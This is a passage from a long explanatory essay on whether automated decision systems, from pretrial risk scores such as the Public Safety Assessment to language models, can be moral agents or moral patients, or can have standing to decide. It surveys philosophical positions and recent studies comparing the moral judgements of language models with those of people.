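# Can automated decision systems have ethical standing when their decisions have moral consequences?

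## What would it mean for an automated system to have ethical standing?

An automated decision system is software that makes decisions about people or actions, or makes recommendations that people usually follow. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices and armies use such systems to help decide who waits for trial in jail, who receives a medicine or a benefit, and whom a weapon strikes. These decisions have moral consequences, but people dispute whether the system itself can do wrong, whether anyone can wrong it, and whether people may rightly let it decide. The phrase "ethical standing" loosely covers all three questions, so two people who disagree about it may be answering different ones.

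We will use one example throughout, the decision to jail or release a defendant before trial. More than ten million people a year are booked into jail in the United States, according to *Evidence to Move Forward* (Lovins and Magnuson, 2026), a study of pretrial scoring in Multnomah County, Oregon. Most come before a judge within about a day and a half. The law presumes them innocent, but the judge worries that a released defendant will miss court or commit a crime before trial.

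### Three kinds of system

The simplest software for this job applies a fixed rule. Koepke and Robinson, in *Danger Ahead* (2018), mention one such rule, automatically releasing broad categories of people charged with misdemeanors (minor offences). A clerk with a list could apply this rule just as well, and anyone who reads it can know its results in advance.

A statistical score works differently, because its makers derive it from past cases. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures created one well-documented example, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), in 2013 from the records of 1.5 million cases. Only about half were usable, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), an initiative that guides courts in using the tool. In the other cases, the data were incomplete or the defendant had stayed in jail and so had no chance to miss a hearing. The researchers used logistic regression,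 which estimates how much each fact about a person shifts the odds of an outcome. They then rounded the results into points, which made scoring easier and, they hoped, helped the tool work in new places (Stanford Law School, 2019).

The whole tool uses nine facts about a defendant, and the score for missing court uses four of them, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists. Lovins and Magnuson give the points:

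| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | 1 |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for two or more |
| A missed hearing longer ago than that | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 7, converts to a group from 1 to 6. A thirty-year-old with one misdemeanor conviction, another charge pending, and one missed hearing last spring scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, which means group 4. In Multnomah County, about 35% of people in group 4 missed court at least once, compared with 14.5% in group 1 and 43.2% in group 6. The arithmetic is simple, but APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids scoring by hand, to avoid human error.

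The third kind is a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to produce more text. A court could give one the police report, the criminal record and the defence lawyer's account of why the defendant missed that hearing, and receive a page of reasons and a recommendation. The model can take in facts that the points table has no row for, and its makers cannot look up in advance what it will recommend, as they can with a table. It is easy to show that a points table understands nothing, but that tells us very little about whether a language model understands anything.

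### Where prediction ends

Suppose the thirty-year-old is now in front of the judge. The statistical work has shown only that about a third of people with this kind of record miss a hearing. That rate describes a group, and Lovins and Magnuson warn that the tool gives no actual probability for a single person. The rate also varies by place. In *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025) studied 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found that 48.5% of the highest-risk group appeared in court as required. For the same top score, a *Sample Release Matrix* from the Superior Court of Calaveras County and the Calaveras County Probation Department, in California, shows a 65% likelihood of appearing.

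More data will not settle whether a one-in-three chance of a missed hearing is enough to justify jail. Stevenson and Mayson consider the parallel question for crime in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022). If each detainee has a probability *p* of committing some crime during a given period, the state must jail 1/*p* people for that period to prevent one such crime, on average. At a 20% chance of assault, that means jailing five people to prevent one assault. In the highest-risk group of one widely used tool, the chance of rearrest for a violent offence within a month was 2.5%, so the state would have to jail forty people for a month to prevent one, on average.

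To find out what such a trade is worth, Stevenson and Mayson asked people to imagine being both the detainee and the crime victim and compare the two harms. The median respondent rated a day in jail as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. Somebody who thinks a month in jail is a modest inconvenience could accept every probability in the paper and still want to jail far more people. Somebody else could accept the same probabilities but reject the trade altogether, because they believe the state may never lock up a responsible adult just to prevent a future crime.

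The paper excludes missed hearings, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Jailing everyone in Multnomah's group 4 would mean jailing nearly three people for each one who would have missed court. Mayson and Stevenson know of no statute or court that has stated the acceptable risk as a numerical probability over a defined period.

Courts that use the PSA turn its scores into consequences with a grid called the release conditions matrix. Local officials match each pair of scores (one for missing court, one for a new arrest) to a level of supervision. The thirty-year-old scores 5 points on the new-arrest scale, which is group 4, the same group as on the missing-court scale. On the Calaveras grid, that pair leads to release with reminders of court dates and the conditions that the law requires of everyone. A stricter county could order weekly check-ins for the same scores. Koepke and Robinson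 write that these frameworks "embody crucial moral judgments" and complain that they escape public debate. APPR, which oversees the tool, accepts that the frameworks embody moral judgments. Its *Responsible Use of the PSA* tells each jurisdiction to build the grid on its "shared values and priorities", and adds that no grid should recommend detention and that scores alone should never justify it.

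APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives an example of why the grid cannot simply follow the score. A person with no record who faces a first-degree violent charge will score very low. Many jurisdictions therefore advise judges to consider closer supervision for such charges whatever the score, and in doing so they decide how much the seriousness of an accusation should count.

Prediction differs from moral choice, but the two are not fully separate, because someone has to choose what to predict and what to count. APPR's *PSA Scoring Manual* (2022) counts a past hearing that the defendant missed while in hospital as a failure to appear, though staff may mention the hospital to the judge. It does not count a hearing missed while in jail. These rules are judgements about fairness, made before anyone computes a score.

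Multnomah's judges use the PSA to set how closely to monitor defendants they have decided to release, not to choose whom to release. The harder case is a court where the software's output in effect determines whether the defendant goes home.

### Agent, patient and the standing to decide

Ethical standing might mean, first, being a moral agent, that is, a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), most accounts of responsibility require that the agent had some causal control over the outcome, could know and consider the likely consequences, and was free to act otherwise. A judge who jails the thirty-year-old normally meets all three conditions.

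Ethical standing might instead mean being a moral patient, a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. The defendant is a moral patient, since jail is bad for the defendant even if it inconveniences nobody else. Many philosophers tie this status to sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. If software were a moral patient, deleting or overworking it could wrong it.

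Ethical standing might also mean standing to decide, the moral entitlement to make a given decision about others, which is distinct from the ability to decide well. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), James Moor gives the example of a robot that might be competent to choose somebody's next meal, though that person could still justifiably prefer to choose it herself. Similarly, a law professor in the public gallery who predicts missed hearings better than the judge does still has no right to send anyone to jail.

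Ordinary cases show that something can have one of these statuses and lack another. People blame a company for knowingly selling contaminated food, and demand that it apologise and pay, without supposing that it feels anything. Some philosophers think the blame belongs to the people inside the company, but blaming the company makes sense to almost everyone. An infant's pain matters as much as anyone's, yet nobody holds the infant responsible for what it breaks. A competent stranger is both an agent and a patient but still has no right to decide whom you marry or whether you have an operation.

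The three ideas are distinct, but they may still depend on one another. Tollon (2019), in *Moral Encounters of the Artificial Kind*, argues that a being need not be a patient to be an agent, so a machine without feelings might still qualify as an agent. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, holds that only sentient beings can act for moral reasons, which would rule out that possibility. Defining the terms will not resolve their disagreement about what acting for a reason requires.

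### Moor's four categories

Discussions of machine ethics often start from a classification by the philosopher Moor, who used the word "agent" much more broadly than the definition above does.

Moor's weakest category is the *ethical impact agent*, anything whose operation has ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch qualifies if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. An *implicit ethical agent* has ethical considerations built into its design. Moor's examples are the cash machine, which must pay out the right amount, and the cockpit alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Implicit ethical agents can also be bad. Moor describes a computer that a virus has set to send spam as having a built-in vice.

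An *explicit ethical agent* can identify ethically relevant information in various situations, work out what to do, and reasonably resolve conflicts between principles. Moor says that such an agent acts from ethics, whereas the cash machine merely acts in accordance with it. He had to take his example from fiction, using Isaac Asimov's robots, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* makes ethical judgements in the same way and also has consciousness, intentionality (thoughts that are about things) and free will. The standard example is a normal adult human.

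All three kinds of pretrial software are ethical impact agents, but that category is broad enough to include the watch. The fixed rule is also an implicit ethical agent if its drafters chose it to protect the liberty of people charged with small offences. The PSA is fairly clearly an implicit ethical agent too, because its design gives defendants the benefit of the doubt. When staff cannot establish whether an out-of-state conviction was for a violent offence, the scoring manual tells them to leave it out. A score can also have built-in vices. Koepke and Robinson expect many of these tools to overestimate risk because their makers trained them on records from before recent bail reforms. Neither the rule nor the score can detect when a case raises an ethical problem that its designers missed.

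The language model is harder to classify. Given the file, it can identify that the missed hearing fell during a hospital stay, weigh the presumption of innocence against a witness's safety, and change its recommendation when the lawyer supplies a new fact. That looks like Moor's third category, explicit agents, but whether it qualifies depends partly on which version of Moor one reads. In *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, Moor (2007) requires only that an explicit agent have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree. By that wording, a current language model probably qualifies in at least some situations, and the category is no longer fictional. By the stricter wording, which requires the agent to act *from* ethics, fluent reasons are not enough, because the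 model might have produced the same recommendation without them.

Nothing in the model's output shows that it belongs in the fourth category, full ethical agents. Véliz would say the same of the third, explicit ethical agents, because she doesn't distinguish between the two. Czyszczoń (2025) raises a more practical doubt about the scheme, asking whether it still has regulatory value now that the European Union has its AI Act.

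### How the answers bear on one another

Moor did not think every "ethical agent" on his list could deserve blame. He says people could hold robots that fall short of the fourth category causally responsible and then repair them. But repairing the software does not give a defendant who wrongly spent a month in jail anyone to hold accountable. Véliz concludes that if the software is not a moral agent, someone else needs to take responsibility for what it does. The candidates include the judge, the officials who drew the grid, and the people who built the tool. Whether any of them can fairly be blamed is a separate question, particularly where judges have relied on scores they did not fully understand, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports of some American courts.

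The court need not switch the software off just because it is not a moral agent. A cash machine is not a moral agent either, and banks do nothing wrong by letting it block a withdrawal. Moor himself thought a robot might be the wiser choice for distributing aid after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human effort had been dangerously incompetent. Nor would being a moral agent or a moral patient give a language model the right to jail the thirty-year-old, any more than it gives the professor in the gallery that right.

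To conclude that a system may not decide because it is not a moral agent therefore requires another premise, for instance that only someone who can be held responsible for jailing a person may order it. That premise may well be true, but it needs its own defence. It would still permit software that only advises a judge, and the less often the judge departs from the advice, the closer the software comes to deciding.

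## Can a system without a mind be a moral agent?

Suppose a court lets a program order release or detention with no judge involved, and the program jails the thirty-year-old for a month for missing the hearing while in hospital. The program's order does serious harm. On one view, the program can be a moral agent without a mind, so long as nobody goes on to blame it. Others think that nothing without feelings can be a moral agent, however well it reasons.

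### Agency at a chosen level of description

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, wanted to discuss whether machines act well or badly without first settling whether machines think or feel. They begin with a level of abstraction, which is the set of features that somebody chooses to observe when describing a system. A passenger describes a lift by its buttons and doors, while an engineer describes the same lift by its motor current and cable tension. (They defend the method itself in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction* (2004).) At a given level, a system counts as an agent if it meets three criteria:

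1. Interactivity: it changes its state in response to a stimulus.
2. Autonomy: it can also change its state without a stimulus.
3. Adaptability: it can change the rules by which it changes state.

The PSA's points table meets only the first condition. If a clerk adds a pending charge to the file, the score goes up. But the table does nothing until somebody enters a case, and its points stay the same until its makers revise them.

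Suppose a county buys a scoring system that recalculates its points every night from that day's court attendance. A clerk who sees only files and scores would find that it meets all three criteria: it responds to files, it changes overnight without anyone touching it, and by March it treats the same record differently than it did in January. An engineer who can read the code would find a fixed procedure that takes in attendance records and puts out points. At the engineer's level, the nightly changes are responses to those records and the rules never change, so the system is not an agent.

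A language model is harder to classify. When left to work through a queue of files, it starts each one unprompted, and notes it kept on the first thirty-nine may change how it handles the fortieth. An observer could call this a change of rules or only a change of state, depending on what they count as the rules.

The defendant could reasonably object that who has read the code shouldn't determine whether an agent jailed them. Floridi and Sanders accept that it does, and they could add that the same is true of people, since a neuroscientist can describe a judge at a level where only cells and signals appear. The method doesn't by itself favour machines. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the same levels to show how computers differ from human moral agents, and asks whether a program that rewrites itself could ever free its designer from responsibility.

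Floridi and Sanders define a moral agent as an agent whose actions can do good or evil. They treat morality as a threshold on whatever the observer is measuring. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They find this most informative when the observer is measuring numbers. For example, the court's program might be forbidden to detain anyone whose estimated chance of a violent offence within the month is below 20%. If it broke this limit even once in ten thousand cases, it would be evil, and nearly every judge would be evil by a similar standard.

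Someone also has to choose the 20% limit. If the court raised it to 30%, a good program could become evil without any change to its code, so "evil" in this sense seems to mean little more than failing a test that people have set.

The view is easier to accept because it separates accountability from responsibility. An agent is accountable for a good or bad outcome if it is the source of that outcome. To be responsible as well, it must also have what Floridi and Sanders call "the right intentional states". Coeckelbergh (2009) reports in *Virtual moral agency, virtual moral responsibility* that they also count dogs as moral agents that bear no responsibility. The program would then be accountable for the month in jail roughly as a dog is accountable for a bite.

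### What the wider definition leaves out

Floridi and Sanders openly accept that their view has the drawback of enlarging the class of moral agents. Their critics think this drawback is too serious to accept.

Véliz objects to Floridi and Sanders's use of "accountable". She argues that to be accountable is to be answerable to others for how one acts, and that a program answers to nobody. Floridi and Sanders had accused their opponents of confusing identifying a moral agent with evaluating it. Véliz replies that morality consists in evaluation, so we must also be able to praise or blame anything we can identify as a moral agent. Ordinary usage won't settle the dispute, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that responsibility overlaps with accountability, liability and plain causation. Véliz also remarks that tornadoes operate without human help, which is no evidence that they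 are agents. That point is weaker than it looks, because Floridi and Sanders's three criteria include adaptability, and a tornado does not revise the rules by which it moves.

Deborah Johnson argues in *Computer Systems* (2006) that computers are not moral agents because they lack intentions. She sets out five conditions from the traditional account of moral agency and finds that computers meet four. They fail the other because they have no "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom. But unlike a flood, a risk score has a purpose, which is to sort defendants, and Johnson thinks that being built for a purpose keeps computers within the scope of morality.

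This objection has a problem because it relies on freedom. A judge's decisions may also follow from upbringing and the state of the judge's brain, so Johnson needs an account of freedom that applies to the judge but not to the program. Tollon argues that standard accounts of agency include so much disputed metaphysics that it is unclear whether humans qualify as agents.

Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, mostly avoids the metaphysics by asking what a concept is useful for. A good concept highlights something important without hiding something else important. He mainly criticizes a still wider view, which counts even a speed bump as a moral agent because it enforces a rule about speed. This view usefully reminds us that objects shape what people do, but it hides that we can argue with a driver and can only rebuild or remove a speed bump.

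By Brey's own standard, moral agents can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, are expected by others to behave morally, and are responsible for what they do. He grants that some intelligent programs may come to meet the first two conditions. Since Floridi and Sanders count machines as moral agents only by dropping the third, Brey would rather call such programs "quasi-moral agents". He suggests the term "moral factor" for everything else that helps to bring about a moral outcome. A speed bump and a pothole both slow traffic, so the speed bump is an intentional moral factor and the pothole an accidental one.

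For the PSA, "moral factor" can replace "moral agent" without loss, and nobody will take it to mean that the points table is at fault. The term fits the language model less well. A defence lawyer can change a language model's recommendation by arguing with it about the missed hearing, so we can no longer distinguish people from all machines by saying that machines have to be rebuilt while people can be argued with. Brey anticipated programs that explain their moral deliberations and accept correction, but he thought that without free will or the capacity to feel blame, they could have at best a sort of quasi-responsibility.

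### Going by appearances

Coeckelbergh thinks both camps are asking a question nobody can answer. We have no access to a machine's mind, but we have none to one another's either, and we still blame people. A court deciding whether a defendant acted freely relies on how the defendant appeared and behaved. Coeckelbergh therefore proposes "virtual" moral agency and responsibility, which we ascribe according to how a being appears when we deal with it. If a robot appears rational, free and aware of what it is doing, we are justified in holding it virtually responsible, whatever is going on inside it. Blame and punishment would be virtual too, so it would be enough for the robot to look unhappy when scolded. He is wary of such punishment, which he suspects would make society less humane.

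In 2009 he judged that no existing machine appeared to be a moral agent and that none was likely to soon, so users and designers should take the blame. A language model that apologises for the month in jail, explains its mistake and promises to check hospital records in future comes much closer to appearing to be one. This is a problem for the proposal because the company selling the model can train it to apologise, and has a reason to do so if a convincing apology shifts some of the blame from the company to the model.

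The courtroom comparison is also less helpful than it seems. Suppose a judge shortens a sentence because the defendant seemed sorry, and later learns that the defendant was acting. The judge would feel deceived, which makes sense only if the apparent remorse was supposed to be evidence of what the defendant felt. Coeckelbergh allows that some reconstructions of a crime are more adequate than others, but it is hard to see what could make them so except a closer match to what the person actually did and thought.

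### The moral zombie

Véliz thinks that what goes on inside decides the matter. She borrows a device from the philosophy of mind, the zombie, which is an imaginary creature physically identical to a person and indistinguishable in behaviour, but with no experience at all. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects the vulnerable, insults and betrays people, and feels neither guilt nor pleasure about any of it. Algorithms are partial versions of this creature, because they take over some human decisions and feel nothing. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

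1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, a being must know from experience what pain is like.
2. A being that feels nothing cannot value anything. What we call its values are items on a list, perhaps with a number for how much each one weighs.
3. A being that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, because a reason has to matter to whoever acts on it.
4. A moral agent must be able to act for moral reasons.
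5. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
6. So moral zombies and algorithms are not moral agents.

The first premise requires only some sense of what pain and pleasure are like. That is enough for someone who has never given birth to sympathise with a woman in labour. But if a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it hurts, and the zombie steps back, Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Véliz takes the link between feeling and action from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act.

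She admits that she cannot prove the fifth premise, just as she cannot prove that rocks feel nothing, and she puts the burden of proof on anyone who says that algorithms feel. A machine that did feel could in principle be a moral agent, though she suspects it would need something like a body.

Véliz merges two of Moor's four categories, the explicit and the full ethical agent, because she claims that nothing without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. This claim is partly a prediction about performance, so unlike the rest of her argument, it can turn out to be wrong. She supports it by arguing that programs follow proxies for morality. A program told never to make people cry would not vaccinate children, and however many exceptions its makers add, it will eventually mishandle a new kind of case. This is a fair description of a program with hand-written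 rules, but a language model does not work from such a list and can readily explain why a crying child should still have the injection.

Other examples in the paper have also become dated. Véliz wrote in 2021 that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons, and that the programs that find vulnerable customers for worthless colleges cannot decide to quit. Language models now change their recommendations when people give them reasons, and they refuse some tasks on moral grounds. She could answer that those grounds come from training, so a model that refuses is still following instructions. But Gogoshin (2023) points out in *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* that people also get their values partly from outside. We don't usually think that a well-brought-up person is merely following instructions. If Véliz is right that language models are not moral agents, the reason must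 be that they feel nothing.

She also has a practical worry that blaming algorithms will let the people who built and bought them escape blame. This is a good reason to be careful about calling algorithms moral agents, but it isn't evidence about whether they are.

### Four capacities without consciousness

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, imagines a team that can give a robot any capacity except phenomenal consciousness, and asks whether the robot could be a moral agent. This question is broader than Véliz's claim about sentience, because phenomenal consciousness covers all subjective experience, including the look of a square. If a moral agent needs no subjective experience, it doesn't need to feel pain or pleasure. The robot would still have access consciousness, meaning that its memory and reasoning can use the information it holds, whether or not holding it feels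 like anything.

Semler examines four capacities that moral agency seems to require, beginning with action. On the standard theory, an event is an action if the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. Believing that Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything in particular, and neither does wanting a marker in order to write on a whiteboard. Some theories tie desire to pleasure, but Semler answers that if satisfying a desire causes pleasure, the pleasure is not the same thing as the desire.

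A moral agent also needs moral concepts, which toddlers lack. Pain is the difficult one, but a robot that had never felt pain could still know that people in pain want the pain to stop, that causing it is bad, and how it changes what people do. Semler argues that we use this third-person knowledge to think about somebody else's pain, and that it is enough for an agent to work out its obligations. The philosopher Rodogno had argued otherwise, using the example of a blind person who identifies colours with a device. She can sort objects by colour, but on his view she misses part of what "red" means because she can't grasp how colours affect people's moods. Semler replies that she can learn that blue calms people, and even why, and that it would be odd to say she has no concept of red at all.

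Semler says that responsiveness to moral reasons has three parts. The pretrial program would have to notice that the hospital stay is morally relevant, treat it as counting against jail, and be capable of deciding differently if the file had shown that the defendant stayed at home. Véliz says that an agent changes course for a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. People often feel such a pull, but they sometimes decide against it, and we don't call someone unresponsive to reasons because she weighed them coolly.

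Somebody could do all of this by following a moral rulebook without understanding any of it, so Semler adds moral understanding as a fourth capacity. By a test taken from the philosopher Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is wrong can follow an explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case. None of these abilities obviously involves a feeling. People conclude that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer without knowing what its suffering is like, and someone who has never been a refugee can see why being one matters.

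Semler acknowledges a gap in these examples, which is that everyone in them feels something. The person who has never been a refugee has probably been frightened and homesick, and Véliz requires only some experience of pain and pleasure that can be extended to other cases. No known being has moral understanding without consciousness, so Semler has no actual example to offer. Semler instead asks the other side to explain why knowing that pain is bad is not enough, and why having felt pain would help anyone understand morality more broadly, including wrongs that hurt nobody, such as a broken promise that the victim never discovers.

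Even an agent that understood all this might not be motivated to act on it. Semler first points out that most philosophers reject the theory that people act only for their own pleasure. I don't think a follower of Hume needs to worry about that.

Humeans can agree that a person who helps a stranger isn't doing it to feel good and still hold that caring about the stranger is partly a feeling.

Semler's second answer, that a desire is any state that combines with beliefs to produce action, is better. A robot could have such a state aimed at other people's welfare. It might even be less selfish than we are, since it would have no pleasures of its own to protect. Gogoshin adds that most everyday wrongdoing comes from weak will, selfishness and inattention, and sees no clear reason why machines should be especially prone to these. The disagreement with Véliz is therefore over whether a state that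 steers behaviour towards other people's good without any feeling counts as caring about them.

Unlike Floridi and Sanders, Semler keeps the demanding definition, on which a moral agent can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. People do a great deal without conscious thought and can still be responsible for it, as a driver is for a collision caused by braking late out of habit. That is a problem for any critic who says that only consciously intended actions make someone a genuine source of action.

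### Psychopaths and companies

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence is not enough for moral agency. Many psychopaths reason well but lack guilt, remorse and sympathy. They can report what other people consider wrong, but they feel no conviction about it, and Véliz follows the philosopher Neil Levy in denying that they are full moral agents. An obvious objection is that psychopaths are sentient, since they feel pain and pleasure. She replies that sentience is necessary for moral agency but may not be sufficient, and that moral emotions, which only a sentient being can have, may be necessary too. She also cites research that found more callousness in psychopaths with a higher tolerance for pain.

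Semler suggests two other readings. Psychopaths may understand morality but fail to act on it, which would make them bad moral agents. Or they may fall short of agency because of their wide-ranging problems in governing their own behaviour, which have little to do with sympathy. Psychopaths differ from other people in several ways at once, so their case cannot settle which reading is right. And because they do have experiences, their case could show at most that a moral agent needs moral emotions, which reveals very little about a being with no experience of any kind.

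Companies raise the opposite difficulty because they seem to be responsible for things but feel nothing. For example, the three directors of a food company might vote on whether a batch is contaminated and on whether contamination would require a recall.

| | Is the batch contaminated? | Would contamination require a recall? | Personally favours a recall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
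| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company acts on the majority's answers to the two questions, it recalls the batch, even though only one director favours a recall. The company seems to have acted for a reason, and its decision is not just the sum of what the directors wanted.

Floridi and Sanders count organisations as moral agents. Véliz's premises imply that the company itself cannot be one and that any blame belongs to the directors. Many people would accept that. Someone who thinks the company itself is to blame must either give up the claim that every moral agent is sentient or weaken it to require only that some part of the agent can feel. The company would meet the weaker requirement, because each vote came from a person who can suffer. Semler anticipates this reply and doesn't rest the argument on companies, saying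 only that if they aren't moral agents, lack of consciousness isn't the reason.

We can test the weakened claim further by imagining that the company replaces its directors with language models, one at a time, while the votes and the stated reasons stay the same. Anyone who thinks the company stops being a moral agent when the last human director leaves has to explain what that director's feelings contributed to its moral agency.

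### Must a moral agent also be a moral patient?

If moral agency requires sentience, and sentience makes a being a moral patient, then every moral agent is also a moral patient. The "organic view" leads to the same conclusion on biological grounds. Tollon takes it from the philosopher Steve Torrance, who set it out in 2008 and leaned towards it without fully endorsing it. On this view, only organisms can be sentient, and only sentient beings can be objects of moral concern or moral appraisal. An organism synthesised in a laboratory could qualify, but a computer could not.

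Torrance gives two supporting arguments. The first is that moral decisions require "empathic rationality", which means identifying with what others are experiencing and using this in deciding. A program could work out that jail will make the defendant miserable, but it would not really understand the misery. The second argument tries to explain why organisms have experiences and machines don't. An organism maintains itself by exchanging material with its surroundings and keeping a boundary against them, so it has a stake in its own survival. People assemble and repair computers, which have no such stake.

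Tollon replies that plants and single-celled organisms also maintain themselves, yet few people think they have experiences. Torrance gives no argument that experience needs this kind of history, or that programming could never produce experience. This seems right, and it leaves the biological part of the organic view with little support.

Tollon's other objections concern sentience. Nobody has defined it clearly, so in practice people judge it by resemblance to humans. Fish use tools and cooperate, but they have no cries or facial expressions that we recognise, and we give them less concern than we give mammals. We also cannot check our guesses. Tollon compares the British game show *Would I Lie to You?*, in which players guess whether a story is true and the storyteller then reveals the answer. Nobody ever reveals the answer about sentience, and a brain scan shows blood flow rather than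 a feeling. He concludes that moral agency should not depend on inner states of this kind, and that a machine could be responsible for something even if it could not appreciate its punishment.

These objections show that we would be bad at applying a sentience requirement, but not that the requirement is false. If Véliz is right and we cannot tell whether a program feels anything, then we cannot tell whether it is a moral agent, which would be inconvenient but might still be true.

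Rejecting the requirement that moral agents be conscious also has an odd consequence. Semler notes that philosophers have traditionally thought of moral agents as a subset of moral patients. If patients must be conscious but agents need not be, a program could wrong the defendant although nobody could wrong the program, even by deleting it.

### What each side has to defend

The PSA is not a moral agent on any of these views. It fails two of Floridi and Sanders's three criteria, gives no user the impression of dealing with a person, and has no beliefs, desires or concepts. The dispute matters for language models and later systems.

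Excluding a very capable model from moral agency on Véliz's grounds requires defending the premise that only felt experience can give an understanding of harm. Observing that humans learn about harm that way is not enough, since a machine might learn about it differently. Including the model on Semler's grounds requires defending the premise that a state can be a desire for someone's good purely because of what it does. Floridi and Sanders have to show why we should call something a "moral agent" if nobody can fairly blame it. Defenders of the organic view have to explain what self-maintenance has to do with having experiences.

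If Semler is right, a language model would not need to be conscious to be a moral agent. It does not follow that any existing model is one. Semler excludes cash machines and simple chatbots, does not claim that current AI systems possess concepts even when they use moral words accurately, and expects artificial moral agents to take a long time to develop. A model would have to apply its moral concepts consistently in unfamiliar cases, and the reasons it gave would have to be the ones that determined its decision.

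Semler also argues that people who oppose robot judges could no longer object simply that a robot is not a moral agent, because a future robot might be one. They would have to explain why a moral agent that has never felt anything should not sentence people.

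## How good is the moral judgement of current AI systems?

Researchers can partly test whether a language model meets Semler's conditions of applying moral concepts consistently and giving the reasons that determined its decision. Most of their tests so far are simpler and check whether models choose what people would choose.

### Who gets the kidney?

Earlier researchers had asked people which of two imagined patients should get the only available kidney. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) gave the same choices to nine language models. The team, led from Penn State, presented the results in June 2026 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. The human participants had no specified medical training, according to *Who gets the kidney?*, a Penn State news report on the study (Fetzer, 2026).

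One experiment used fourteen pairs of patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Like most people, the models generally favoured younger patients and lighter drinkers. Most people also favoured the patient with more dependants, but Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the one with fewer. GPT-4o and the two DeepSeek models favoured the patient with more dependants only when the patients were otherwise alike.

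Larger differences appeared when several traits favoured different patients. In another experiment, each patient was young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and healthy or in remission from skin cancer, and 289 people had judged all 28 possible pairs. They generally put age above drinking, but sometimes passed over a young patient who drank frequently and had had cancer. Many models put drinking above age. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash always chose the rare drinker, regardless of age and health, and the DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking and health.

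The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. About 17% of the human answers went against the majority, compared with 0.2% to 6% of each model's answers over sixty repetitions. When Dickerson and colleagues added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in nearly every scenario and the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the model that flipped most often, though far less than people. Rewording the option as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information" made little difference.

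This uniformity may not be a fault. Seventeen people in a hundred disagreeing with the rest is different from one person wavering, and patients might reasonably want the same facts to produce the same decision. Dickerson and colleagues reply that a hospital would consult one model repeatedly, so the minority's view would disappear from its decisions. That is a good reason not to let one model decide everything, but it doesn't show that the model judges badly. Hosseini suggests in Fetzer's report that people may flip coins to avoid accepting agency, which isn't clearly a virtue.

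Fine-tuning (further training on examples) narrowed the gap. The team fine-tuned four smaller open models on 3,960 choices by 132 people, then tested them on other choices by the same people. The best, Qwen-3-14B, predicted 77% of the choices, up from 58%. The models also began to flip coins, but over 60% of their flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

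A decision tree, which is essentially a flow chart fitted to the same data, predicted 78% of people's choices. Few people would say that a flow chart understands why a patient's children might matter. So a model's agreement with people about who should get a kidney doesn't show whether it understands the choice.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, and their particular preferences may not carry over to newer ones. But the general pattern also appears in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), which compared models with people on real-life dilemmas. It found that models matched human judgements when people agreed with each other, but when people disagreed, the models drew on a narrower set of values than the people did.

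### Advice that people prefer

Models do better when people rate their advice. In an early experiment of this kind, 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by GPT-4 and by people without knowing which were which, and they rated GPT-4's higher (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*).

Danica Dillion and colleagues compared GPT-4o's moral advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025). They used fifty dilemmas from The Ethicist, his New York Times column, and 900 people rated the advice. According to The Decoder, the raters found GPT-4o's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. GPT-4o also used more moral and positive language, which may explain part of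 its lead.

Another problem, which Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) point out in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, is that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, so the model could have encountered Appiah's answers before giving its own. To avoid this, they used twenty columns that appeared after GPT-4's release. They gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies so that it would match his style, and recruited academics and clergy with expertise in ethics, as well as business students and lay people. When participants chose between GPT-4's advice and Appiah's without knowing which was which, they preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time. The experts preferred it 55.5% of the time, but there were too few of them to distinguish this from an even split.

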